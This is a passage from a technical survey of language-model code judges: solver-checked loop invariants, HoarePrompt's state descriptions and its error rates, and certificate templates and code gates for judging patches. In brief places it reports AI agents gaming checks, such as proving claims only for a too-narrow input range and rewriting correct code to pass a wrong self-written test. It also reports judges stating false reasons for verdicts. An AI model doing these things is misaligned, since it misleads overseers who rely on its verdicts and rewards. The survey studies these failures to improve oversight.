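| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.158 → 0.231 | 42.9% → 40.7% | 41.2% → 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.231 → 0.259 | 38.2% → 33.3% | 38.7% → 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.209 → 0.250 | 14.2% → 10.5% | 68.1% → 69.2% |

With the extra tokens, all four models rejected fewer correct programs, but only Qwen2.5-Coder-32B became clearly better at catching incorrect ones. The two largest models missed slightly more bugs than before.

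### Invariants that a solver checks

If a loop description is written in logic, ordinary software can check it. An SMT solver is a program that tries either to prove that a logical formula is always true or to find values that make it false. In several systems from 2026, a language model proposes an invariant, and a solver or a verifier built on one checks the three conditions. *ESBMC (2026)*, a survey of the verifier of that name, describes missing invariants as the main obstacle to k-induction on complex loops. It also covers an iterative process in which the verifier returns rejected proposals to the model. The systems differ mainly in what they return to the model.

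*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses three types of counterexample, one for each condition. The first is a possible starting state that the invariant wrongly excludes. The second is a pair of states for which the invariant is true before a pass and false after it. The third is a final state that the invariant allows although it violates the requirement, such as m = 1, j = 11 and a = 10 in the earlier example. The model supplies simple facts, and a search program uses the counterexamples to combine them into candidate invariants.

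LimICE also builds the invariant one part at a time, so that each accepted part can help to prove the next. Suppose x and y both start at 0, and each pass of a loop adds 1 to x and then adds x to y. The claim that y is never negative cannot be proved on its own, because the proof would have to cover a pass that starts with y = 0 and x = −5. Once LimICE has established that x is never negative, it can prove the claim about y. The accepted parts also give the model a record of the proof's progress. Fan and colleagues report that LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic. With a model of only 7 billion parameters, it solved 326 and 32.

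Li and colleagues look for the mistake in the model's reasoning instead. Telling the model only that its invariants for the a-and-j loop were correct but insufficient made matters worse. It replaced its bound on a with "a is between −m and m". This is the required result, but a pass does not preserve it, since a could go from m to m + 1. Their system, LORIS, therefore has the model prove the failed condition in English, step by step. A separate session translates each step into a logical implication, which a solver checks. In this case, one step relied on j being m + 1 when the loop ends, and the solver found that this does not follow from j > m. LORIS reported that step, and the model added the missing bound.

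With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five attempts, and 93.1% of all attempts succeeded. Of the successful attempts, 41.2% needed at least one round of feedback. Li and colleagues manually checked 108 steps that had been translated into logic and judged 90 of the translations correct. A bad translation can result in misleading feedback to the model, but it cannot cause a false invariant to be accepted, because a verifier checks the final proposal separately.

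This feedback did not fix every failure. In one program, the proof depended on recognizing that a branch could never run, but the model kept repairing its reasoning about that branch. In another, the model responded to a failed proof by weakening or deleting the invariant, when it needed to add a fact about which branch the loop would take.

The third system, VerIbMC, splits a rejected invariant into pieces and sorts them into provable, disprovable and unknown. Pirzada and colleagues give an example in which x starts at 1 and y can be anything:

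```
while (x <= 10) { y = 10 - x; x++; }
```

The program must end with y below 10. Suppose the model proposes that y = 0 and that either x = 1 or x + y = 11. The whole proposal fails because y = 0 is false at the start. VerIbMC keeps the second part, which is provable. That part is sufficient because x is at least 11 after the loop, which makes y = 11 − x at most 0.

The lists of sorted pieces go into the model's next prompt. Pirzada and colleagues also tried adding concrete counterexamples, but these did not help and often made results worse, especially with smaller models. They suspect that the longer prompts made the model lose track of useful information.

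VerIbMC did best with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, solving 431 of 499 problems. The model was not needed for 186 of the 499. The verifier settled 111 unaided, and a search through simple comparisons between variables and constants settled another 75. Without that search, the lists or the splitting, GPT-OSS-120B still solved 428. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B benefited more from them, solving 307 problems without them and 332, 334 and 342 in three runs with them. Of the proofs that came from a model's proposals, 65.1% came in the first round.

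These experiments do not establish which feedback is best. In the tests by Li and colleagues, LORIS solved 445 of the 460 programs, while LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, which return counterexamples, solved 414 and 409 with the same model. But the three systems differ in more than their feedback. On another collection of 366 problems, for which Pirzada and colleagues compared published results, Clause2Inv solved 356, LORIS 351 and VerIbMC 346.

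### How much a checked invariant settles

The number of problems solved is a weak measure of how well these systems would judge programs. Most of the test programs are correct, and the score is the number that the system proves correct. Failing to find an invariant does not show that a program is wrong, so the system may have to leave the question open. Most of the test programs are also short, with a single loop over whole numbers. Of VerIbMC's 431 proofs, 14 hold only if integers can grow without limit, whereas C integers overflow.

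The third condition needs a formal statement of what the program should achieve, which a judge with a requirement in English does not have. The first two conditions do not involve the requirement, and VerIbMC checks only those two when it tests a single piece of an invariant. A judge could do the same with a loop description that a model had translated into logic. For the program that keeps only the last digit, "x is 2 raised to the number of passes" would fail the second condition. A vague description such as "x is a whole number" would pass, so the check would catch false descriptions but not uninformative ones.

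A proof may also cover too few inputs. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and prove claims about 31 small programs in a language whose operators had swapped meanings. For one loop that added numbers, some agents proved a claim only for inputs of zero or less, even though the task required positive ones. The proof was valid, and only a separate check of which inputs it covered rejected it.

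Zhai and colleagues also tested whether lessons from earlier failed proofs would help. Experts had turned these failures into written procedures, such as one for comparing a proposed invariant with the state the program actually reached. GPT-5.6 Luna produced acceptable claims for 19 of the 31 programs with the procedures, and for 15 with either the acceptance rules alone or the rules plus general advice of the same length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash managed 16 with the procedures, 17 with the rules alone and 18 with general advice, and it reached its spending limit more often when it had the procedures. All these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The procedures also did not reliably prevent narrow claims. On a program that counted even numbers, the Luna agent with the procedures restricted its claim to inputs of zero or less, while the agents without them did not.

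## The effect on missed bugs and false alarms

Descriptions are useful to an overseer only if they lead to better verdicts. Bouras and colleagues measured this on CoCoClaNeL, their dataset of the 645 Codeforces programs mentioned earlier. The Python programs come from contests held in the first half of 2024, and 322 of them failed Codeforces' own tests.

Many of the wrong programs are nearly correct. For each problem, the researchers looked for up to three cases in which someone submitted a wrong program and then a correct one as their next submission, and kept both. Where they could, they added one program that passed about half the tests and one that failed only one test. The programs average 25 lines. The problems have an average difficulty rating of 1206, and a contestant with that rating has an even chance of solving a problem rated 1206 at first sight.

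### Overall scores

Bouras and colleagues compared HoarePrompt with three simpler methods. With a bare prompt, the model gives only a verdict, and with a step-by-step prompt, it explains its reasoning first. The third method accepts a program only if it passes all the model-written tests described earlier. The researchers ran each experiment three times on four models from 2024. The table gives the MCC.

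| Model | Bare prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Model-written tests | HoarePrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.109 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.096 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.099 | 0.250 |

HoarePrompt scored highest with every model. Its average MCC was 61% above that of the step-by-step prompt and 72% above that of the bare prompt. These percentages look large partly because the starting scores were so low. On Qwen2.5-72B, MCC rose from 0.193 to 0.259, and the share of correct verdicts rose from about 59% to 63%. With 645 programs, chance can easily move a single MCC by about 0.04, but it is unlikely to explain an improvement on all four models.

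The model-written tests did worst on the three larger models. They accepted only 2.3% of wrong programs on average, but they rejected nearly all the right ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance with other models, whose test suites caught 94% to 99.8% of wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of right ones. Suites that accepted a known correct solution rejected at most 5% of the other correct solutions. One trusted solution can therefore screen out most bad suites, but a judge of new code usually doesn't have one.

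### Which errors became rarer

The rates of missed bugs and false alarms moved in opposite directions. Each cell below gives the rate for the bare prompt, then the step-by-step prompt, then HoarePrompt.

| Model | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% → 43.7% → 30.0% | 15.1% → 47.8% → 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 76.7% → 56.2% → 40.7% | 12.8% → 31.8% → 36.2% |
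| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.8% → 28.6% → 33.3% | 22.6% → 52.7% → 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% → 27.2% → 10.5% | 51.3% → 57.8% → 69.2% |

(The paper's figures for Llama with the step-by-step prompt contain misprints. They have the model accepting 72.8% of right programs and rejecting 32.9% of them, which adds up to more than 100%. If 72.8% is correct, the false rejection rate is 27.2%, and the overall scores in the same row then imply 57.8% false acceptances instead of the printed 51.4%.)

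False acceptances averaged 25.4% with the bare prompt, 45.9% as printed (47.5% with the correction) with the step-by-step prompt, and 50.2% with HoarePrompt. Three of the four models accepted more incorrect programs with HoarePrompt than with the step-by-step prompt. The fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, caught more bugs with HoarePrompt but also rejected more correct programs.

To see how MCC can rise while more wrong programs pass, write a for the share of right programs that the judge accepts and f for the share of wrong programs that it accepts. When half the programs are wrong, the formula for MCC simplifies to

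$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{a-f}{\sqrt{(a+f)(2-a-f)}}$$

The numerator of MCC is the gap between the two acceptance rates, a and f. If a judge becomes more lenient, both rates go up, and MCC improves as long as a rises more than f. With Llama, switching from the bare prompt to HoarePrompt raised a from 67.1% to 89.5% and f from 51.3% to 69.2%, so the gap grew from 15.8 to 20.3 points. The denominator shrank from 0.98 to 0.81, because it becomes smaller when a judge gives most programs the same verdict. These two changes contributed about equally to the rise in MCC from 0.161 to 0.250.

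An overseer who has only the verdict needs to know how far to trust it. Since half the programs in this dataset are wrong, the answer follows from the error rates:

| Model | Accepted programs that were wrong, bare prompt → HoarePrompt | Rejected programs that were right, bare prompt → HoarePrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% → 44% | 49% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 35% → 38% | 47% → 39% |
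| Qwen2.5-72B | 37% → 38% | 44% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% → 44% | 40% → 25% |

Compared with the bare prompt, HoarePrompt made rejections more trustworthy but not acceptances. Compared with the step-by-step prompt, it made acceptances slightly more trustworthy, lowering the share of accepted programs that were wrong by one to five percentage points.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how the overseer uses the verdicts. Fewer false alarms help in code review, but missed bugs matter more in training, because wrong programs that are accepted get rewarded. If Llama judged 1,000 programs, half of them wrong, it would accept about 346 of the wrong ones using HoarePrompt and about 256 using the bare prompt.

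Each method in this experiment gave only a yes or no, so it is hard to separate how readily it accepts programs from how well it tells correct programs from buggy ones. For a clearer comparison, the judge could give each program a probability of being correct, and researchers could set each method's threshold so that all methods reject the same share of correct programs. The better method would then be the one that misses fewer bugs.

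### The remaining mistakes

Bouras and colleagues read through HoarePrompt's wrong verdicts to find their causes. Besides faulty generalization about loops, they found descriptions that left out an important boundary case, which biased the judge toward calling code correct, and descriptions that did not clearly distinguish between states. Some errors arose where one function called another, and others where a loop reused a variable name and the model confused two different values.

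In these cases the description itself was incomplete or false. Occasionally a correct program used an unusual approach and the descriptions failed to convey its purpose. A better description would not help in the cases mentioned earlier where the judge ignored a description that contradicted its verdict. The researchers do not say how many mistakes had each cause, so their audit can't show whether improving the descriptions would help more than improving the judge's use of them.

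### Cost and equal computation

HoarePrompt used 64 times as many tokens as the step-by-step prompt. With Qwen2.5-72B, it used 196 million tokens instead of 3.2 million. Many of these tokens are worked examples that HoarePrompt resends with every request. Training a model to write descriptions could make the examples unnecessary, but HoarePrompt would still use 39 times as many tokens as the step-by-step prompt. The version that describes each loop in one step used only 6.4 times as many tokens as the step-by-step prompt, and its average MCC was about 28% higher.

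No baseline received as much computation as HoarePrompt. The researchers used the three runs to average out randomness in the results and did not combine them into a single verdict. With the same amount of computation as HoarePrompt, an overseer could use the step-by-step prompt to generate about 64 answers per program and take a majority vote. The overseer could also make the vote stricter, for example by rejecting any program judged wrong in at least a quarter of the answers.

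Voting would help only where the model is sometimes right. In the earlier test, Llama rejected the faulty maximum-product program in half of its low-temperature answers without descriptions, so a strict vote would have caught the bug. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the program in all 60 answers, so no voting rule would have caught it. Without an experiment of this kind, it remains unclear how much of HoarePrompt's gain comes from the descriptions and how much from the additional computation.

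In a smaller experiment, Bouras and colleagues used HoarePrompt's verdicts as feedback for models writing programs. On 100 problems, Llama solved 30 in a single attempt, 29 with feedback from model-written tests and 33 with feedback from HoarePrompt. GPT-4.1 solved 37, 42 and 47 respectively under the same conditions. HoarePrompt's lead over model-written tests was four problems for Llama and five for GPT-4.1, which could be due to chance.

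Llama's attempts show how a false rejection can damage code. In one problem, the program must determine whether a tower can have exactly m cubes after n moves, where every move adds or removes one cube. The model wrote a correct program, but it also wrote an incorrect test in which a tower could have no cubes after one move. It then changed the program to pass this test, which made the program wrong.

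### When the verdict comes before the reasons

HoarePrompt made judges more lenient, but another study found that asking for explanations made them stricter. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 tasks from three collections of short programming exercises and paired a correct solution to each with a buggy one. They gave five models three prompts. The first asks only whether the code meets the requirement. The second also asks for a short explanation, and the third for an explanation and a fix. These are the results of the first and third prompts on HumanEval, a set of 164 exercises:

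| Model | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% |

With the longer prompt, GPT-4o went from 4 missed bugs to none but raised 77 more false alarms, and its MCC fell from about 0.73 to 0.39. An overseer might still prefer the longer prompt if only missed bugs mattered, or HoarePrompt if only false alarms did.

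The judges' explanations for false rejections were often vague. Of 4,190 explanations, 48% cited a logic error, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14% cited a requirement that did not exist, 13% cited a boundary case that the code handled correctly, and 12% were based on a misreading of the requirement.

Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first, so this result isn't evidence against making a judge write before it decides. In the longest one, the model is asked to answer only yes or no, then to explain a "no", and then to fix the code. A language model produces its text in order, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it. The instructions themselves must have changed the verdicts, probably because a request to explain and repair faults suggests that there are faults to find.

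The explanations sometimes contradicted the verdicts. A separate GPT-4o checker found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's answers to the two prompts that asked for explanations. In 93% of them, the verdict was "no" but the explanation supported the code. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of those it accepted the code and then described a fault.

An early verdict can also lead a model to give false reasons for it. *CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) describes a model judging a correct program that searches a list for the largest number that occurs at least as many times as its value. The model first stated that the program lacked a required function. It then claimed, as evidence, that the program did not consider how often a number occurs, although the code counts each number's occurrences and compares the count with the number's value.

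HoarePrompt and the step-by-step prompt instead put the verdict after the reasons. In the experiment on Codeforces programs, the step-by-step prompt reduced average false rejections from 63.0% to 38.9% and increased false acceptances, the opposite of what Jin and Chen saw. So their finding shouldn't be taken as evidence that writing state descriptions makes a judge too strict. But the two experiments used different models and programs, so the order of verdict and reasons may not be the only cause of the difference.

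*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, tests a prompt closer to HoarePrompt. It tells the model to summarize what the program should do, describe what the code does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4% with the original prompt. These figures cover only correct programs, so they don't show whether the model also accepted more wrong ones.

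### Whether the reasons name the real defect

A judge can reject a wrong program for a bad reason. Jin and Chen checked for this by having GPT-4o compare the explanations for correct rejections with labels that describe each bug. Explanations matched the labeled symptom, such as a wrong output or a crash, in at least 91% of cases for every model and collection, but matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75%.

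Neither figure is a good measure of whether the judge found the defect. The symptom is easy to match, because nearly any explanation of a bug will mention a wrong output. The type of bug can be too strict a test, as one of Jin and Chen's examples shows. A program meant to count a number's digits loops until the number equals 12 instead of 0. The explanation identified this condition and gave the correct value, but it counted as a mismatch because it described the problem as missing logic and the label was "value misuse".

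*Solver to System* (2026) checked explanations more directly, though on a very small sample. The models judged whether programs for solving physics equations were valid, and an expert reviewed their explanations in 20 cases where they had correctly rejected a corrupted program. Ten of the explanations came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the expert found false claims about the code in four of them. A language model checking the same ten found false claims in six.

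A proposed fix is easier to check than an explanation because it can be run. Jin and Chen used this to build a filter for rejections, which runs the original program and the judge's corrected version on tests. If both pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to "correct". It does the same if the original passes and the fix fails. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands.

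Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced false rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose from 3.7% to 4.6%. However, the filter relied on the benchmark's own tests. An overseer with such tests could run them on the original program, so the results provide little evidence of how well the filter would work on new code without tests.

### Judging a summary instead of the code

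Tong and Zhang had models analyze a program in ordinary prose, without tracking its states, before judging it. In the first of two requests, the model compares the code with the requirement and writes an analysis. In the second, it sees only the analysis and turns it into a verdict. With GPT-3.5 and no reference solution, this method raised accuracy on HumanEval programs in five languages from 65% to 73%. It also did better than a step-by-step prompt. Among 600 wrong verdicts, 53% came from mistakes about the code's logic, 26% from mistakes about the requirement, and 21% from unnecessary demands for error handling.

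Patel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation*, separate the two steps further. In their system, CoCoA, the first request produces an explanation of what the code does, without a verdict. In the second, the judge compares this explanation with the requirement without seeing the code. HoarePrompt's judge sees both the descriptions and the code, so it may detect a false description.

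The main score for CoCoA is F1, which combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that the judge accepts. A lenient judge can score well on F1. Half the programs in the test were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would get an F1 of 66.7 and an accuracy of 50%. With GPT-4o-mini on hard contest problems, CoCoA raised the best F1 from 42.8 to 66.7, but its accuracy was only 51.2%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of correct programs and 95% of incorrect ones.

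A 2026 revision of the paper compares CoCoA with the 2025 prompt that asks the model to describe the code and then compare it with the requirement. On the Python version of HumanEval, with GPT-4o-mini, CoCoA's accuracy was 71.5%, against 61.5% for that prompt. Judging from the scores, CoCoA raised fewer false alarms but missed more bugs, accepting about 75% of correct programs instead of 29% and about 33% of incorrect ones instead of 6%.

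Patel and colleagues also tried five levels of detail in the explanation. Short explanations caused more false acceptances, mostly because they omitted small bugs, such as `<=` in place of `<`, which the judge then could not discover. With more detailed explanations, the judge again rejected correct programs. The most detailed prompt differed from the second most detailed mainly by asking about edge cases that the code failed to handle, and it often had the lowest F1. As in Jin and Chen's study, asking about faults seems to have made the judge more likely to report them.

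The explanations also raised F1 scores by up to about 10% when the model that wrote them knew the requirement. Patel and colleagues conclude that knowing a program's purpose helps a model understand it. But this knowledge could also lead the model to describe what the program should do instead of what it does, much as a misleading variable name could. A higher F1 doesn't show which happened, because such false descriptions would make the judge more lenient, and leniency can raise F1.

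### Prompt wording and newer models

Comparisons between judging methods also depend on how researchers phrase each prompt. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a coding task and added irrelevant notes about the answers. One note said that the first answer contained rich formatting and entertaining trivia. When the task was to write tests, this note reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%, although the answers had not changed. Accuracy often rose when a note favored the better answer and fell when it favored the worse one.

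Choosing between two answers is a different task from judging a single program, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods. Bouras and colleagues varied the wording only for the maximum-product program and used one wording per method on the full dataset.

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, by Tambon and Papadakis, later tested HoarePrompt on three newer open models, including Qwen3-Coder-30B. The paper compared it with their own system, TRAILS, on CoCoClaNeL and a second dataset. TRAILS generates inputs, runs the program on them, and asks a model whether each output is right for its input. The model sees the requirement but not the code. TRAILS consistently had a higher MCC than HoarePrompt, and its MCC was up to 39% above that of a step-by-step prompt.

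One example is a game in which Alice moves first. With 2 coins in one wallet and 1 in the other, the program printed that Bob would win. A model that read the code followed its logic and accepted that answer. A model that saw only the input and output worked out that Alice should win, which exposed the bug. This approach requires running the program, and it discards inputs that make the program crash, so it can miss a bug whose only symptom is an occasional crash.

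Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they can describe the program's states even when asked only for a verdict. The available results for these models cover unaided judgments and do not isolate the effect of prescribed descriptions. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal specifications that it had written itself from Codeforces problems. It wrongly rejected 26 of 336 correct specifications (8%) and wrongly accepted 49 of 191 incorrect ones (26%), so it was over three times as likely to accept a wrong specification as to reject a right one. These counts give an MCC of about 0.69, far above any score in HoarePrompt's experiment, although judging specifications is a different task.

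## Evidence templates for changes to large codebases

Describing every block already took a lot of computation for HoarePrompt's short contest programs. A repository may contain thousands of files, and its state includes configuration settings, stored data and the inner workings of every library it loads. No judge could describe all of this, and for most changes it would be pointless, because a patch typically alters only a few functions. The hard part is working out which unchanged code affects the result.

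Ugare and Chandra at Meta have the judge fill in a certificate before it gives a verdict. The certificate is a template of premises, traced paths and conclusions. The judge is an agent that can search the repository and read files over up to 100 steps. It cannot run the repository's code or tests, but it may run short scripts of its own to check how the programming language behaves.

### Tracing tests instead of states

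The main task gives the judge two patches for the same bug and asks whether the repository's tests would have the same results with both. If one of the patches is a trusted fix, the answer also shows whether the other one works. Two groups of tests count. Fail-to-pass tests come with the bug fix and should fail before it and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests already passed and should continue to pass. If T contains all the tests in both groups, the patches p₁ and p₂ are equivalent when

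$$\forall t\in T:\ \mathrm{result}(t,p_1)=\mathrm{result}(t,p_2)$$

The certificate starts with premises, which state what each patch changes and what the tests check. For each test, the judge then claims that the test will pass or fail with each patch and traces the code to explain why. If the patches produce different results on a test, the judge presents that test as a counterexample. Otherwise, it must explain why no counterexample exists. The conclusion applies the definition above to the traced results.

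Each trace serves as a chain of state descriptions for a single run. The test's set-up is the precondition, and its assertion is the postcondition. Because the test specifies the input, the judge can follow a loop one iteration at a time and doesn't need an invariant.

The drawback is that the certificate covers only what the tests run. The template tells the judge to consider only edge cases that existing tests exercise, so two patches count as equivalent even if they behave differently on an input that no test uses. A judge that predicted every test result correctly would also repeat the tests' mistakes, including the rejection of correct solutions by some tests in SWE-bench Verified. The judge also decides which pass-to-pass tests need traces, since the template requires them only where the patches could affect those tests differently.

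### A function hidden behind a familiar name

An example from Django, a web framework for Python, shows what a trace can reveal. Two patches try to fix the display of two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. If `year` stands for the year of the date, they return these values:

```
format(year, "04d")[-2:]     # Patch 1
'%02d' % (year % 100)        # Patch 2
```

Python's built-in `format` function would turn the year 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are "76". Patch 2 divides 476 by 100 and keeps the remainder, which is also 76. A judge with an ordinary prompt went through this calculation and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

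With the certificate, the judge looked up the functions that each patch calls. On line 340 of the same file it found another function named `format`, which expects a date. Python searches a file's own definitions before its built-in functions, so Patch 1 calls the local `format` and passes it a number. The completed certificate, in condensed form, looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premises | Patch 1 calls `format` on the year, Patch 2 uses the remainder, and the new test checks years before 1000 |
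| Trace with Patch 1 | The local `format` tries to read the day from the number 476, which has none, so the program stops with an error and the test fails |
| Trace with Patch 2 | 476 % 100 is 76, so the test passes |
| Counterexample | The test for years before 1000 |
| Conclusion | Not equivalent |

The ordinary judge did the arithmetic correctly, but it made a wrong, unstated assumption about which function the name referred to. Describing the values before and after the line would not have exposed the mistake, because a judge that made the same assumption would have written that the result was "76".

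### Results with Claude

Ugare and Chandra first tested the template on 170 difficult pairs of patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Their percentages correspond to 100 pairs in which both patches passed all the tests and 70 similar-looking pairs in which only one did. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Ordinary prompt | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 88.8% |
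| Equivalent pairs judged different | 22 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Differing pairs judged equivalent | 15 of 70 | 12 of 70 |
| MCC (calculated from these counts) | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

If the passing patch in each pair serves as the trusted fix, judging an equivalent pair different is a false rejection, and judging a differing pair equivalent is a false acceptance. Accuracy rose by 15 percentage points on equivalent pairs but by only 4 on differing ones. The drop in false rejections is too large to be chance, but catching three more bad patches out of 70 could easily be luck. HoarePrompt also mainly reduced false rejections, whereas Jin and Chen found that asking for explanations and fixes increased them.

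The judge took 2.8 times as many steps with the certificate as with the ordinary prompt. Ugare and Chandra did not make the ordinary judge read for as long, so some of the gain may come from reading more code rather than from the template.

In a second test, the judge compared 200 randomly selected patches, half of them correct, with the reference fixes from SWE-bench Verified. It could also read the new tests. The table shows accuracy for Opus 4.5 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model.

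| Method | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One request with the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One request with the patches and the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent with an ordinary prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent with the certificate | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A simple measure of textual similarity between the two patches reached 73% with the cutoff that worked best on these same 200 patches. Exploring the repository did not help Opus until the template was added.

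Ugare and Chandra describe 93% accuracy as approaching the reliability needed to provide rewards in training. However, they do not break down the errors by type, and for training that breakdown matters more than the total. Opus made 14 mistakes with the certificate, so it could have accepted anywhere from none to 14 of the 100 bad patches.

*Dockerless* uses questions written for each patch instead of a fixed template. A model reads the bug report and the reference patch and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it could break. Other copies of the model search the repository for answers, and a final request turns them into a score. On attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems, the score ranked a correct patch above an incorrect one 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4 and 73.2% for GLM-5 without special training. Dockerless was trained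 on patches with known test results, so the comparison doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

### Where the template did not help

Sonnet 4.5 benefited from the certificate when comparing patches but not on Ugare and Chandra's other tasks. In one of these, models answered 15 questions about code in real repositories, and two other models graded the answers using experts' criteria. A version of the template for this task raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0%. Sonnet scored 84.8% with the template. Its score without the template was either 84.2% or 85.3%; the figures in the paper's table and text differ.

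The remaining task was to find the lines of code that made a test fail. Its template links each suspected location to a claim about the code, and each claim to a premise about the test. This can stop a judge from blaming the place where a program crashes when the fault is elsewhere. In one Java bug, a function called itself forever. Opus blamed that function when given the ordinary prompt, but with the template it traced the bug to an earlier line that had mapped a type to itself.

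Across 90 Java bugs, Opus included every faulty region in its top five guesses for 43 bugs with the template and 39 without it. Sonnet did so for 27 with the template and 28 without. On the easier measure of including at least one faulty region in the top three guesses, Sonnet fell from 46 bugs to 39 with the template. Based on the code questions, Ugare and Chandra suggest that a template may add little when a model is already strong. That can't explain Sonnet's results here, since Sonnet was much weaker than Opus at finding faults.

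In the test with 170 pairs, 12 of the 19 remaining mistakes were missed differences. Typically the judge had not traced all the relevant code or had overlooked an assertion in a test. In the test with 200 patches, Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of error:

- The judge assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions.
- The source code of an outside library was unavailable, and the judge guessed its behavior from function names.
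- The judge noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that it would not affect the tests.

A longer investigation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One code question was whether a program needed its check for an empty directory name. Opus traced five functions, found a way for the name to be empty, and answered that the check was necessary. It had missed code further along that already handled this case.

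A judge using the certificate can still skip cases or make unsupported claims, as Ugare and Chandra's own list of failures shows, although they write that it cannot. The template is part of a prompt, and no program verifies that the judge has followed it.

### The same kind of template on other models

In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the University of California, Davis, and Amazon Web Services, tested certificates with and without such a program. They gave each judge one patch and the code of its tests, but no reference fix, and asked whether all the tests would pass. One group of judges had an ordinary prompt, and another filled in Ugare and Chandra's kind of certificate as plain prose. A third group used a gate, ordinary program code that rejects any verdict until the certificate meets fixed requirements.

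SWE-bench-Live supplied 128 of the patches, mostly for bugs that some AI agents had fixed and others had not. DeepSWE supplied the other 200, for larger tasks whose solutions have a median length of 844 lines. Half the patches in each set were bad. The table gives F1 scores for rejecting bad patches, whereas the CoCoA scores were for accepting correct programs. Each cell lists the scores for the ordinary prompt, the prose certificate and the gated certificate, in that order.

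| Model | SWE-bench-Live | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.598 → 0.583 → 0.654 | 0.537 → 0.581 → 0.619 |
| GLM-5 | 0.256 → 0.268 → 0.543 | 0.104 → 0.056 → 0.173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.171 → 0.162 → 0.494 | 0.019 → 0.000 → 0.073 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.032 → 0.016 → 0.496 | 0.000 → 0.010 → 0.467 |

The prose certificate raised the score in three of the eight cases and lowered it in five. Every change was smaller than 0.05, so the template alone made little difference. The gated certificate had the highest score in all eight cases.

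If a judge used up its 60 turns without giving a verdict, He and colleagues counted the answer as wrong. This explains most of Qwen's scores near zero, and its large improvement mainly means that it finished more often. Calculated this way, F1 also favors strict judges over lenient ones, and a judge that rejected every patch would score 0.667, higher than any score in the table.

### How the gate works

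In He and colleagues' system, the model does not write the certificate directly. It proposes records, such as a claim about one test with a reference to a line of code, and ordinary code decides whether to admit each one. If E is the set of records so far and a is an admitted record, the certificate becomes

$$E' = E\cup\{a\}$$

Nothing ever removes a record, so the model cannot quietly drop a finding that no longer suits its conclusion. After each step, the system shows the model its certificate and the requirements that remain open. The system also assigns each part of the certificate one of four grades:

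| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open | The part is empty |
| Filled | The model has written something, but without a usable reference |
| Cited | The text refers to a file and line that exist |
| Witnessed | The system has run code and observed the claimed event |

The judge model decides when to propose a verdict, but the system accepts it only if it satisfies a licensing rule. For patches, the judge has to analyze a sample of the tests, cite code for each analysis, and record whether each test passes or fails. If it records a failure, it can only reject the patch. To accept a patch, it must record a pass for every sampled test, confirm that each of these tests exists, re-examine its least certain result, and account for the tests it did not trace. The system refuses any verdict that contradicts the records or leaves a required part incomplete.

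Anyone with the certificate and the repository can apply the rule again without rerunning the model. When He and colleagues checked this by shuffling the records of finished certificates 25 times, the rule gave the same decision every time. This confirms that the verdict follows from the records under the rule, but the records may still be false.

### Better judgment or stricter judgment?

The next table shows the two types of error on SWE-bench-Live, calculated from the published scores, with the three methods in the same order as before. The figures for the gated certificate are approximate because they come from averages over three runs. Qwen is missing because so many of its runs ended without a verdict.

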